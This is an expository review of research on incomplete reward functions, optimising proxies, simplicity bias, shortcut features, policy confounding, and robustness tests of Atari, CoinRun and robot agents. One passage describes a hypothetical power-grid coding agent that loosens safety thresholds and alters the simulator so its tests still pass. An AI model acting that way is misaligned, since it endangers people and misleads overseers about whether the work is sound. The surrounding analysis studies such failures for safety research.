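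The tests used simulated designers and rewards with 20 features, in flight shopping and in a 10 × 10 grid. When each question offered a small set of options, as few as five answers led to better choices in new environments than plain inverse reward design, even if the questions were chosen at random. The agent could also infer a reward with hundreds of interactions between features from questions about simple weighted sums.

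But the method only works for features that appear in training. Overnight flights were on sale when Alice wrote her reward, so a question could reveal her opinion of them. Mindermann and colleagues note that their agent cannot infer a weight for lava, which was absent from training. Better questions can therefore help with an underspecified feature, but the agent needs a new environment to learn about one that never varies in training.

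*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) supplies those environments by having the agent keep asking questions after deployment. The agent stores the environments it meets until it has a batch, asks about each one, and carries its updated beliefs to the next batch. Until it has learned enough, it plans cautiously by using the worst sampled reward or penalising disagreement among the samples. In 12 × 12 grids, Liampas found that the agent adapted quickly to features it had not met before. The agent is given a list of feature values for each square, so it has to learn how good or bad a new feature is, but doesn't have to discover that the feature exists. In other methods, people's corrections can sometimes reveal that a feature is missing, and a person can teach a robot a new one.

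### When optimising an incomplete reward makes things worse

A reward function that leaves something out can still be useful. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when optimising such a function eventually does more harm than good.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each one. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, more of one means less of another. The person gives the robot a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or increases the proxy forever if it has no maximum.

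If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy reward omits must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

For a worked example, take an agent that runs a parcel service. Let x be speed and y be care in handling, both of which need staff time, so x + y ≤ 4. Negative values mean a serious shortfall. The customer's utility is

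U(x, y) = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

so extra speed is worth a lot when deliveries are slow and little when they are already fast. The proxy rewards only speed, and the service starts out slow and careful.

| Speed x | Care y | Customer's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −16.00 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,024 |

The proxy score rises in every row. The customer gains at first, is back where they started by the third row, and then loses without limit. Someone who checked the service after the second row would conclude that the proxy worked well.

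Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility ends up below any level you name if two conditions hold:

- **Extreme states are either impossible or bad.** For every utility level u, the possible states with a utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. One way to satisfy this is for each attribute to become less and less valuable, relative to the resources it uses, as it increases.
- **An omitted attribute can fall far enough.** If care could never drop below 1, the service would end at (3, 1) with a utility of −0.63, better than where it began. With a minimum of −10, it ends at −1,024.

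The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the customer's utility were x + y, it would stay at 4 no matter how much care the agent traded for speed one for one. The result holds for any optimisation algorithm, because it depends on the end point of optimisation rather than the steps taken to reach it.

### How far the resource assumptions hold

The theorem describes the limit of what is possible and assumes that the robot has enough power over the world to reach it. Most real systems operate well short of that limit. A parcel service, for example, can often become both faster and more careful by organising itself better. An incomplete proxy can then do good for a long time, and the theorem does not bound how long.

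Some attributes do not compete with each other. If speed depended only on the vans and care only on the packaging, an agent that maximised speed would have no reason to make the packaging worse. It might still do so by accident, but that would not follow from the theorem.

Real losses are usually limited as well. The paper's example is a recommender system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. Optimising only the first two attributes moves it to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), which lowers utility to 14.1, when 20 was possible. The loss stops there because negative values also use up resources when squared, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. Optimisation backfires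 in this example, but the harm is modest. In practice, the possible harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go, which the theorem doesn't specify.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold every omitted attribute at its current value, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. If the parcel service starts at (0, 2), with staff time to spare, the agent can raise speed to 2 without changing care, which is the best outcome. If it starts at (0, 4), the agent cannot raise speed at all, because all the staff time is in use. The larger difficulty is that a robot cannot deliberately hold constant an attribute it does not represent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that limiting a robot's effect on a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

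The second remedy is for a person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This fails in the worst case, because a robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. The paper therefore assumes that the robot wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Under that assumption, the person can build each new proxy from the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and small improvements in it are sure to help. In the parcel example, that means rewarding speed until the service reaches (2, 2) and then stopping.

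The robot must change the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. The person must also see the values of all the attributes, including the ones the robot ignores. The two remedies can be combined by making the proxy from the most and least important attributes at each step. This leads to the best possible state but requires both sets of assumptions.

### How much information a safe objective needs

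Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave open whether a careful designer could easily avoid the bad cases. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information the designer would have to supply to do so. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how the world works and maximises that objective.

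They define a catastrophe as a result that falls below a threshold chosen between the results of two baseline agents. One agent acts without knowing anything about its environment or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. It achieves nothing but does little damage. The other is highly capable and maximises an arbitrary objective, so it may rearrange the world into something people could not live with.

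Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V† is the safety threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. When p is small, any single good outcome the designer describes may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

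For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. Their conclusion that safe objectives are impractical depends on these figures, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

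The theorem depends even more on an assumption about preferences, which is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning how much someone dislikes one blackout therefore tells the agent nothing about how much they would dislike another. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are still an enormous number of alternatives to rank, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

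A reward defined as a weighted sum of features rests on nearly the opposite assumption, because a few weights determine the reward of every outcome. Mindermann and colleagues' agent chose among a million candidate reward functions, and 20 bits are enough to identify one of them. If a short list of features captured what people want, specifying a safe reward could take few bits. The theorem is most worrying if no such list exists or nobody can find it. Human preferences probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and neither line of work establishes where.

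Marklund and colleagues describe how leaving something out of the reward could matter for a coding agent that runs software for a power grid. Its proxy reward is based on reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could penalize either trick after seeing it, but listing all the others beforehand is difficult.

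They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy with a limited amount of optimisation does better than the uninformed baseline. Similarly, stopping at the second row gives the parcel service's customer the best result. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists, but not how to find it. Developers already limit optimisation by ending training early or keeping a trained model close to an earlier version of itself.

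Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then fix its parameters, so it may not be maximising any objective once people use it. The theorem does not settle whether such a model is safe. It also assumes that the objective never changes. Marklund and colleagues think an agent that keeps learning what people want should do better, but they have not yet shown when that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

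## How training makes a network ignore useful features

A network can ignore an important feature even when its sensors capture it, the training data include it and the reward depends on it. This tends to happen when a simpler feature predicts the right answer about as well during training. Suppose a network has to tell white swans from bears. Colour is enough to identify every animal except polar bears. Shape works for polar bears too, but it is harder to learn.

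*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple rules. The bias is often useful, and some researchers credit it for the success of large networks on new data. But Shah and colleagues found that it can be so extreme that a network ignores every feature except the simplest.

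### Scrambling one feature at a time

In their artificial datasets, a feature is simpler if it takes fewer cuts to separate the two classes along it. A *linear* feature takes one cut, since positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. In a *k-slab* feature, the classes alternate in k bands along the line, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts.

One dataset has a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 is enough to classify every example correctly. To find out which features a trained network uses, the researchers scramble some of them by replacing each example's values for those features with the values from another example chosen at random. The scrambled features keep their usual range but no longer carry information about the label.

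Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' score from 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance. Scrambling all 49 complex features left the score at 1.0 and did not change the networks' confidence. The result was the same with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

Whether a network ignores a feature depends on which other features are available. The networks could learn five-slab features, since networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the linear feature. In another dataset, with one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, the networks used only the five-slab one.

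Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They stacked handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset on top of small photographs from CIFAR-10, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

The bias can also reduce accuracy without any distribution shift. In one test, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while each seven-slab feature predicted every label correctly. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95%, and tuning the training settings did not help. On these datasets, neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made them use the complex features.

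### Why the simplest feature wins

The first steps of training already favour simple features. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Let x₁ equal y, and let x₂ be 0 for the negative class and either +1 or −1, equally often, for the positive class. Either feature identifies the class. Early in training, the push on a feature's weight is roughly proportional to the average of y times that feature:

average of y·x₁ = 1

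average of y·x₂ = ½ · (average of +1 and −1) + ½ · 0 = 0

Training starts increasing the weight on x₁ at once but barely changes the weight on x₂. By the time x₂ could become useful, x₁ has already reduced the error. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, most of them noise. After training, the weights on x₁ are larger than those on x₂ by a factor that grows roughly as √d, and the weights on x₂ are still close to their random starting values.

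*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to a much wider class of data. If one feature linearly separates the classes by a wide enough margin, the trained network depends on that feature alone, no matter how many complex features could also separate them. The proof assumes that the features are independent given the label, that the network is infinitely wide and that training converges. In experiments with real photographs, Morwani and colleagues also found networks that depended on only a few directions in the input. Replacing an image's components in all other directions with those of another image had little effect on the output.

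A shortcut doesn't have to be right every time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns the shortcut faster than the feature that matters:

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and of the feature that matters, and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. If the shortcut agrees 95% of the time, the network learns it faster than the feature that matters as long as the shortcut is more than 1.11 times as strong. The network does not learn a shortcut faster if it agrees with the label only half the time, however strong it is.

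Gradient training may not be the only reason networks ignore useful features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that other training methods also favour simple solutions. One explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complex one. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the simple solution took up about a million times as much of the space of possible weights as the complex one.

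### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use by treating learning as data compression. A rule costs L bits to describe. It also costs D extra bits per training example, because its predictions are less accurate than the best possible ones. With N examples, the network should choose the rule with the lowest total:

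total cost = L + N · D

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It could use the background, the bird itself, or every available cue, including details that reveal the photograph's location. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Rule | L | D | Total for 1,000 images | Total for 20,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 100 | 0.2 | **300** | 4,100 | 200,100 |
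| The bird | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,020 | **1,400** | 21,000 |
| Every cue | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | **10,000** |

In theory, the network will switch from using the background to using the bird at 5,000 images, and from the bird to every cue at 450,000. More data therefore makes it more robust at first, but less robust once it uses every cue, because cues tied to particular places may fail in a new one. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with a colour shortcut and complex watermarks, and the networks switched features in the predicted order.

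If the background always matched the bird, it would predict the label just as well and be simpler to describe. Training would then favour the background no matter how much data there was, so it matters whether the training set contains any birds on backgrounds that don't match.

The theory may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the less accurate linear feature. A seven-slab feature saves one bit per example when it is the only way to predict the label. When the linear feature is also available, switching to the seven-slab feature saves only about 0.1 bits per example. Across all the training examples, that may total less than the extra bits needed to describe a more complex rule.

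Training can also end before a network has learned a complex feature. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) studied *parity* features, which depend on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer bit strings make these features harder to learn. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, handled noisy features well but struggled with complex ones, even with a lot of data. Multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks, handled noisy features less well but improved steadily on complex ones as the data grew.

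With a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples sometimes lowered its final accuracy. Its training accuracy was also low, so the problem was slow learning rather than poor generalisation. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Paren increased the number of steps along with the data. The comparison between architectures is less clear because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

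### Features that fade late in training

Longer training can make the problem worse. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) analyses two-layer networks that start with very small weights. Early in training, some neurons line up with a few directions in the data and grow quickly, while the rest stay tiny. The number of these directions does not depend on the number of neurons, so widening the network does not give it more kinds of features.

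They also analyse what happens later in training when the classes form a cross, with one class near each axis. The weights keep growing after the network has classified every example correctly, because larger weights reduce the training loss further. The neurons the network relies on grow, and the others become negligible by comparison. This part of the theory rests on an assumption about a four-neuron network, which they checked by experiment but did not prove.

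They then tested the idea on a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph images, in which each digit always appeared with the same kind of photograph during training. At intervals, they froze the network's features and trained a new classifier on them to recognise photographs paired with random digits.

The new classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The new classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Training a network for longer may therefore make its features harder to adapt to a new environment.

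The drop in accuracy appeared only when the researchers penalised the new classifier for large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the weights became much larger. This suggests that the features had become faint but were still present.

### Missing from the network or only unused

Scrambling shows whether a network uses a feature, but a network can encode a feature without using it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a simple way to test for this. They train a network as usual, freeze everything except its last layer, and train a new last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Because the last layer only weighs the features that earlier layers compute, if the new one performs well, the frozen layers must already have encoded the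 feature that matters.

The main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird's habitat in about 95% of the training images. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a dataset of celebrity faces, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, retraining raised accuracy on the worst combination from 46.9% to 88.3%.

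The network had bird features even when the background matched the bird in every training image. It scored only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained on grey backgrounds. All these networks had already trained on a large general image collection, which may have supplied some of the bird features.

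Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that stacked a digit on top of another picture. When the top digit always predicted the label, the networks scored 0% on the combinations they handled worst. A new classifier trained on the networks' features could still identify the bottom picture accurately if it showed a harder digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, it could do this only if the top digit predicted the wrong label in some training images, but 1% of images was enough.

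These findings are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who measured which features the networks used. Together, the results suggest that a network is most likely to fail to encode a feature when a shortcut is both perfectly reliable in training and much simpler than the feature. If either condition is missing, the network often encodes the feature but gives it too little weight.

Even in the hardest case, the network may keep some of the information. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the images of digits with cars and trucks. It splits trained networks into ranked components and finds that the top-ranked ones respond to the photographs, although the networks' final predictions had shown no sign of this.

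Last-layer retraining can also miss features that a network has encoded. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained new classifiers on earlier layers as well as the last one. In ResNets, a common type of image network, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 16.8 percentage points on coloured digits and by 6.3 points on a dataset of faces. In vision transformers, the differences on the datasets they tested ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points. When retraining the last layer fails, the information may still be present in an earlier layer, especially in a ResNet.

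The choice of data for the new layer matters too. Earlier researchers had found that retraining helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the benefit came mainly from better balance between groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Some methods had improved the balance without using group labels. The experiments did not support the researchers' initial hypothesis, a change in how networks represent their training examples. When the balance really was the same as in training, retraining did not help. A tester who retrained on such data could wrongly conclude that the network had never encoded the feature.

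The test also requires examples where the shortcut and the feature that matters conflict. Someone could use it to check whether a driving network encodes ambulances, but only after realising that ambulances matter and collecting images of them.

### When an agent's habits make a feature redundant

An agent that learns by acting shapes its own training data. Once it settles into a routine, it mostly sees the situations that routine leads to, and it may no longer need some features there. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*. The agent's policy makes one variable predict another, so the agent can ignore the variable that matters and rely on the other.

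The first example is a maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start and must remember it to reach the goal of the same colour. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

1. **The agent explores.** It can reach any part of the maze after either signal, so its location does not reveal which goal is correct. It learns to use the remembered signal when it chooses a goal.
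2. **It settles into a routine.** After a green signal it goes up and follows the top path. After a purple signal it goes down and follows the bottom path.
3. **Its location now reveals the signal.** Whenever it is on the top path, the signal was green. It can choose the right goal from its location alone, so training no longer gives it a reason to use the signal after the first move.
4. **The researchers add ice.** An agent that saw green starts along the top path, but slips to the bottom one.
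5. **It follows its habit.** In its experience, the bottom path has always led to the correct purple goal. It goes there and loses 1 instead of gaining 1.

The agent mistakes a pattern created by its own routine for a fact about the maze. It could have reached the same places after the same signals in the original maze, and probably did early in training, so the icy maze does not require a new kind of knowledge.

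Suau and colleagues express the difference with the *do* operator from causal theory, which means setting a variable from outside:

R(location = green goal) = +1

R(do(location = green goal)) = +1 or −1, depending on the signal

When the agent follows the routine, it reaches the green goal only after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal instead, the signal could have been either colour.

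To check whether the agent had stopped using the signal, the researchers changed the signal in its input and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong effect near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it no longer had an effect there but still had one at the start. The test measures only the policy's output, so the network may still have encoded the signal internally.

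An agent can also ignore a feature it observes at every step. In another grid, the agent observes which row it is in, but its usual route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore this information. It then fails when a diversion sends it through the bottom row. Suau and colleagues also describe an office robot that normally visits the printer room only to make copies. When the corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room and returns with a copy instead of coffee.

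### Which remedies help

Most of the remedies give the agent a wider range of experience. Suau and colleagues compared two standard algorithms. PPO learns only from what the agent did under its current policy or a very recent one, while DQN also learns from a stored record of older experience. In all three test grids, PPO agents first improved in both the original and the altered environment, then got worse in the altered one as they settled into a routine. DQN agents continued to perform well in both.

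DQN's advantage depended on how much experience it stored. In the icy maze, it worked when it stored 100,000 steps, but its performance fell when it stored only the latest 10,000. By the time performance fell, nearly all the stored steps came from the same routine. Making the agent keep taking random actions 10% of the time fixed this, even with only 10,000 steps stored.

For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze, but it was not enough in Key2Door, a grid where the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and too much randomness can change which policy is best.

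Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a common part of many training algorithms can also help. These algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's value Q or its *advantage*:

A = Q − V

V is the average value the agent expects, given the features it uses. Researchers usually subtract V to make training less noisy. Suau proves that the advantage can also be written as

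A = (1 − P) · (Q − Q′)

where P is how often this exact combination of state and action occurs among the states the agent merges, and Q′ is the average value of the other combinations. Common combinations therefore get smaller updates and rare ones get larger updates.

In Suau's version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key, but it might learn to use only its location. At location 6, next to the door, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. The table shows the advantages for an agent that looks only at its location.

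| Chance of taking the best action at each step | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Training on raw values reinforces moving right with a weight of 1 when the agent has the key and a weight of 0 when it doesn't, so the agent soon learns to move right at location 6 whether or not it has the key. Training on advantages reinforces this habit less as it becomes more common, and strongly corrects the agent each time it fails without the key.

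The two scores give the same update on average over unlimited experience. They differ in practice because each update uses a limited batch, which may contain only examples with the key. Larger batches helped agents trained on raw values in two of the three grids but had little effect in the icy maze.

In all three grids, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered environments, while those trained on raw values failed in the altered ones. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, because standard PPO already uses advantages. The likely explanation, according to Suau, is that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the difference between common and rare cases. When Suau turned this rescaling on in Key2Door, the agents failed again.

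The evidence comes from three small grids that the researchers designed to show the problem. Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee the right features. The method also depends on the agent still encountering the rare cases. Under the random policy in the table, the agent moves right without the key on about 8% of its visits to location 6. When it takes the best action 80% of the time, that share falls to about 0.06%, so the strong correction almost never occurs.

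## Tests of game-playing agents, robots and language-model agents

Researchers designed the mazes and grids described so far to bring out particular faults. Similar failures occur in agents trained on standard benchmarks, and researchers find them by changing one thing in the environment and checking whether the score drops. A missing feature, an unused feature or an unfamiliar screen can each lower the score, so researchers can't identify the fault from a lower score alone. How much they can learn from a test depends on what they changed and what they compared the result with.

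### The Pong agents that followed the opponent

In the Atari game Pong, the agent and a computer opponent each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. A game's score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Agents trained with standard methods reach high scores, and Pong has long been one of the easiest tests in the field.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions a person can read. The first stage of each agent lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the ball to a paddle. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. These agents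 had an average score of 17.2 in Pong, compared with 16.4 for ordinary agents trained on the raw image.

The researchers followed one decision through the tree and found that it depended on the heights of the two paddles and very little on the ball. This is because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 99%. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always lined up with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

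The researchers then hid the opponent while letting it play as usual. Both the readable and the ordinary agents fell to the level of random play, although the ball was as visible as before. In a second altered game, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. These changes separate the ball from the visible movements of the opponent's paddle, which always went together in training, so they reveal much more about what the agents rely on than a general increase in difficulty would.

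The readable agents failed because they did not use the ball's position, which the researchers had included in the feature set. The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents, which played well in both the normal game and the one with the hidden opponent. The test does not show whether the ordinary agents' network computed the ball's height and ignored it or never computed it.

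Earlier checks had missed the problem because they relied on *importance maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. These maps don't show what information the agent takes from those parts. Maps for the ordinary agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a good player would watch. Suppose an agent used the ball only to tell which way play was moving, and used the opponent's paddle to decide how high to move its own paddle. The map would correctly highlight the ball, but the agent would still miss the ball once the opponent disappeared.

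In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on normal Pong and another on the altered game, in which the opponent stands still. The first agent scored 16.0 on normal Pong but −12.6 on the altered game, where the second scored 18.1. So the altered game is no harder to learn, and the image contains everything needed to play it. The comparison doesn't show whether the first agent's features included the ball, because training from scratch produces new features as well as a new policy. Testing this would require freezing the old features and retraining only the decision step, as Hüyük and colleagues did in their mazes.

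### Atari games made easier

Robustness tests often make a game harder, so a lower score may reflect only the added difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mostly made games easier. The games' source code is not public, so they overwrote values in each game's memory while it ran. In Pong, whenever the ball moves towards the agent, their program holds the opponent still by resetting its vertical position to the previous value.

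The researchers tested six algorithms, all of which learn from the raw image, on 32 variations of 17 games. DQN and three of its descendants learn the values of actions, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The table gives scores before and after some of the changes.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
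| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars turn black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stop moving | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

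To compare games with different scales, the researchers subtract the score of a random player, R, from the agent's score, M:

change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

In the earlier studies, a random player scored −20.7 in normal Pong and −20.1 in the altered version. Relative to those scores, DQN's lead over random play falls by 87%, from 39.7 points to 5.1.

About 130 people took part in a comparison on 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, which had added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a different maze. IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from raw images, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of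 the 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This is well supported for Pong, where changing one suspected cue produces the expected failure. It is less clear for some other games, because a game that is easier for a person may still be unfamiliar to an agent. The retraining results from 2024 help tell these cases apart. The next table covers PPO agents trained for only 10 million frames, and its human averages come from as few as three players.

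| Change | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered | People, original → altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: cars in one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
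| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

Training on the altered game restores the score in the first three rows but not in Kangaroo or Donkey Kong, so a habit learned in the original game cannot fully explain those two failures. Kangaroo also rewards the wrong behavior. The player, a mother kangaroo, is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. That policy earns nothing when the monkeys are removed. When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their readable agents completed the level. A score of zero in Kangaroo is therefore evidence about the reward and exploration, and only weak evidence about the agent's features.

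In Pong, people's scores barely changed when the opponent stood still, but people lost heavily in both versions. The agent's score fell from far above theirs to about the same level.

*Object-centred* agents, which receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, handled changes in appearance better. When the boxer turned red, the score of a PPO agent using the raw image fell from 99 to −1, while the score of one using masks that mark the objects fell from 94 to 80. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops. The readable decision-tree agents did best, with losses below 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

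An object list can also leave out important information. The list for Ms. Pac-Man omits the walls, so it can be identical in two different mazes. An agent that saw only the current list could not determine which way was open, whatever its policy. This state aliasing follows directly from the list's design, so one can detect it without a score.

### CoinRun and the wrong target

Unlike the Pong agents, which lost their skill when the cue failed, the agent in CoinRun kept its skill but used it for the wrong purpose. The agent runs and jumps through a level full of obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

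The training data are consistent with both interpretations. If the reward is w₁·(touched the coin) + w₂·(reached the end), the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, because both events happen together in every successful training run. The coin is an underspecified feature in the same sense as in the coffee-carrying robot example. CoinRun randomizes level layouts and backgrounds, but this doesn't separate the two events as long as the coin stays at the end.

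The test cleanly separates the two targets, but it doesn't show whether the network represents coins. An agent that recognised the coin but attached no value to it would behave the same way as one that never encoded it. Delfosse and colleagues illustrate in *HackAtari* that importance maps are not enough to reveal the mistake in CoinRun or Pong. In both cases, someone had to change the environment to reveal it.

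### Robots in altered scenes

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "Put the cream cheese on the bowl". Many systems now succeed in more than 90% of attempts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests how well 17 robot policies still perform on eight of LIBERO's 40 tasks when the scene changes. Most of the policies are *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Three are *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

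The benchmark has 22 *static shifts*, which are in place before the robot starts. Eight change the layout or shape of the objects or the space the arm has to move in. Seven add clutter, lookalike objects or an obstruction in front of the target, or alter the scene's colours and textures. Three affect the cameras or image quality, two affect the robot's starting position or calibration, one affects the timing of its control, and one rewords the instruction. Another 20 *runtime shifts* happen while the robot is working, such as the target moving during the approach or the object dropping from the gripper.

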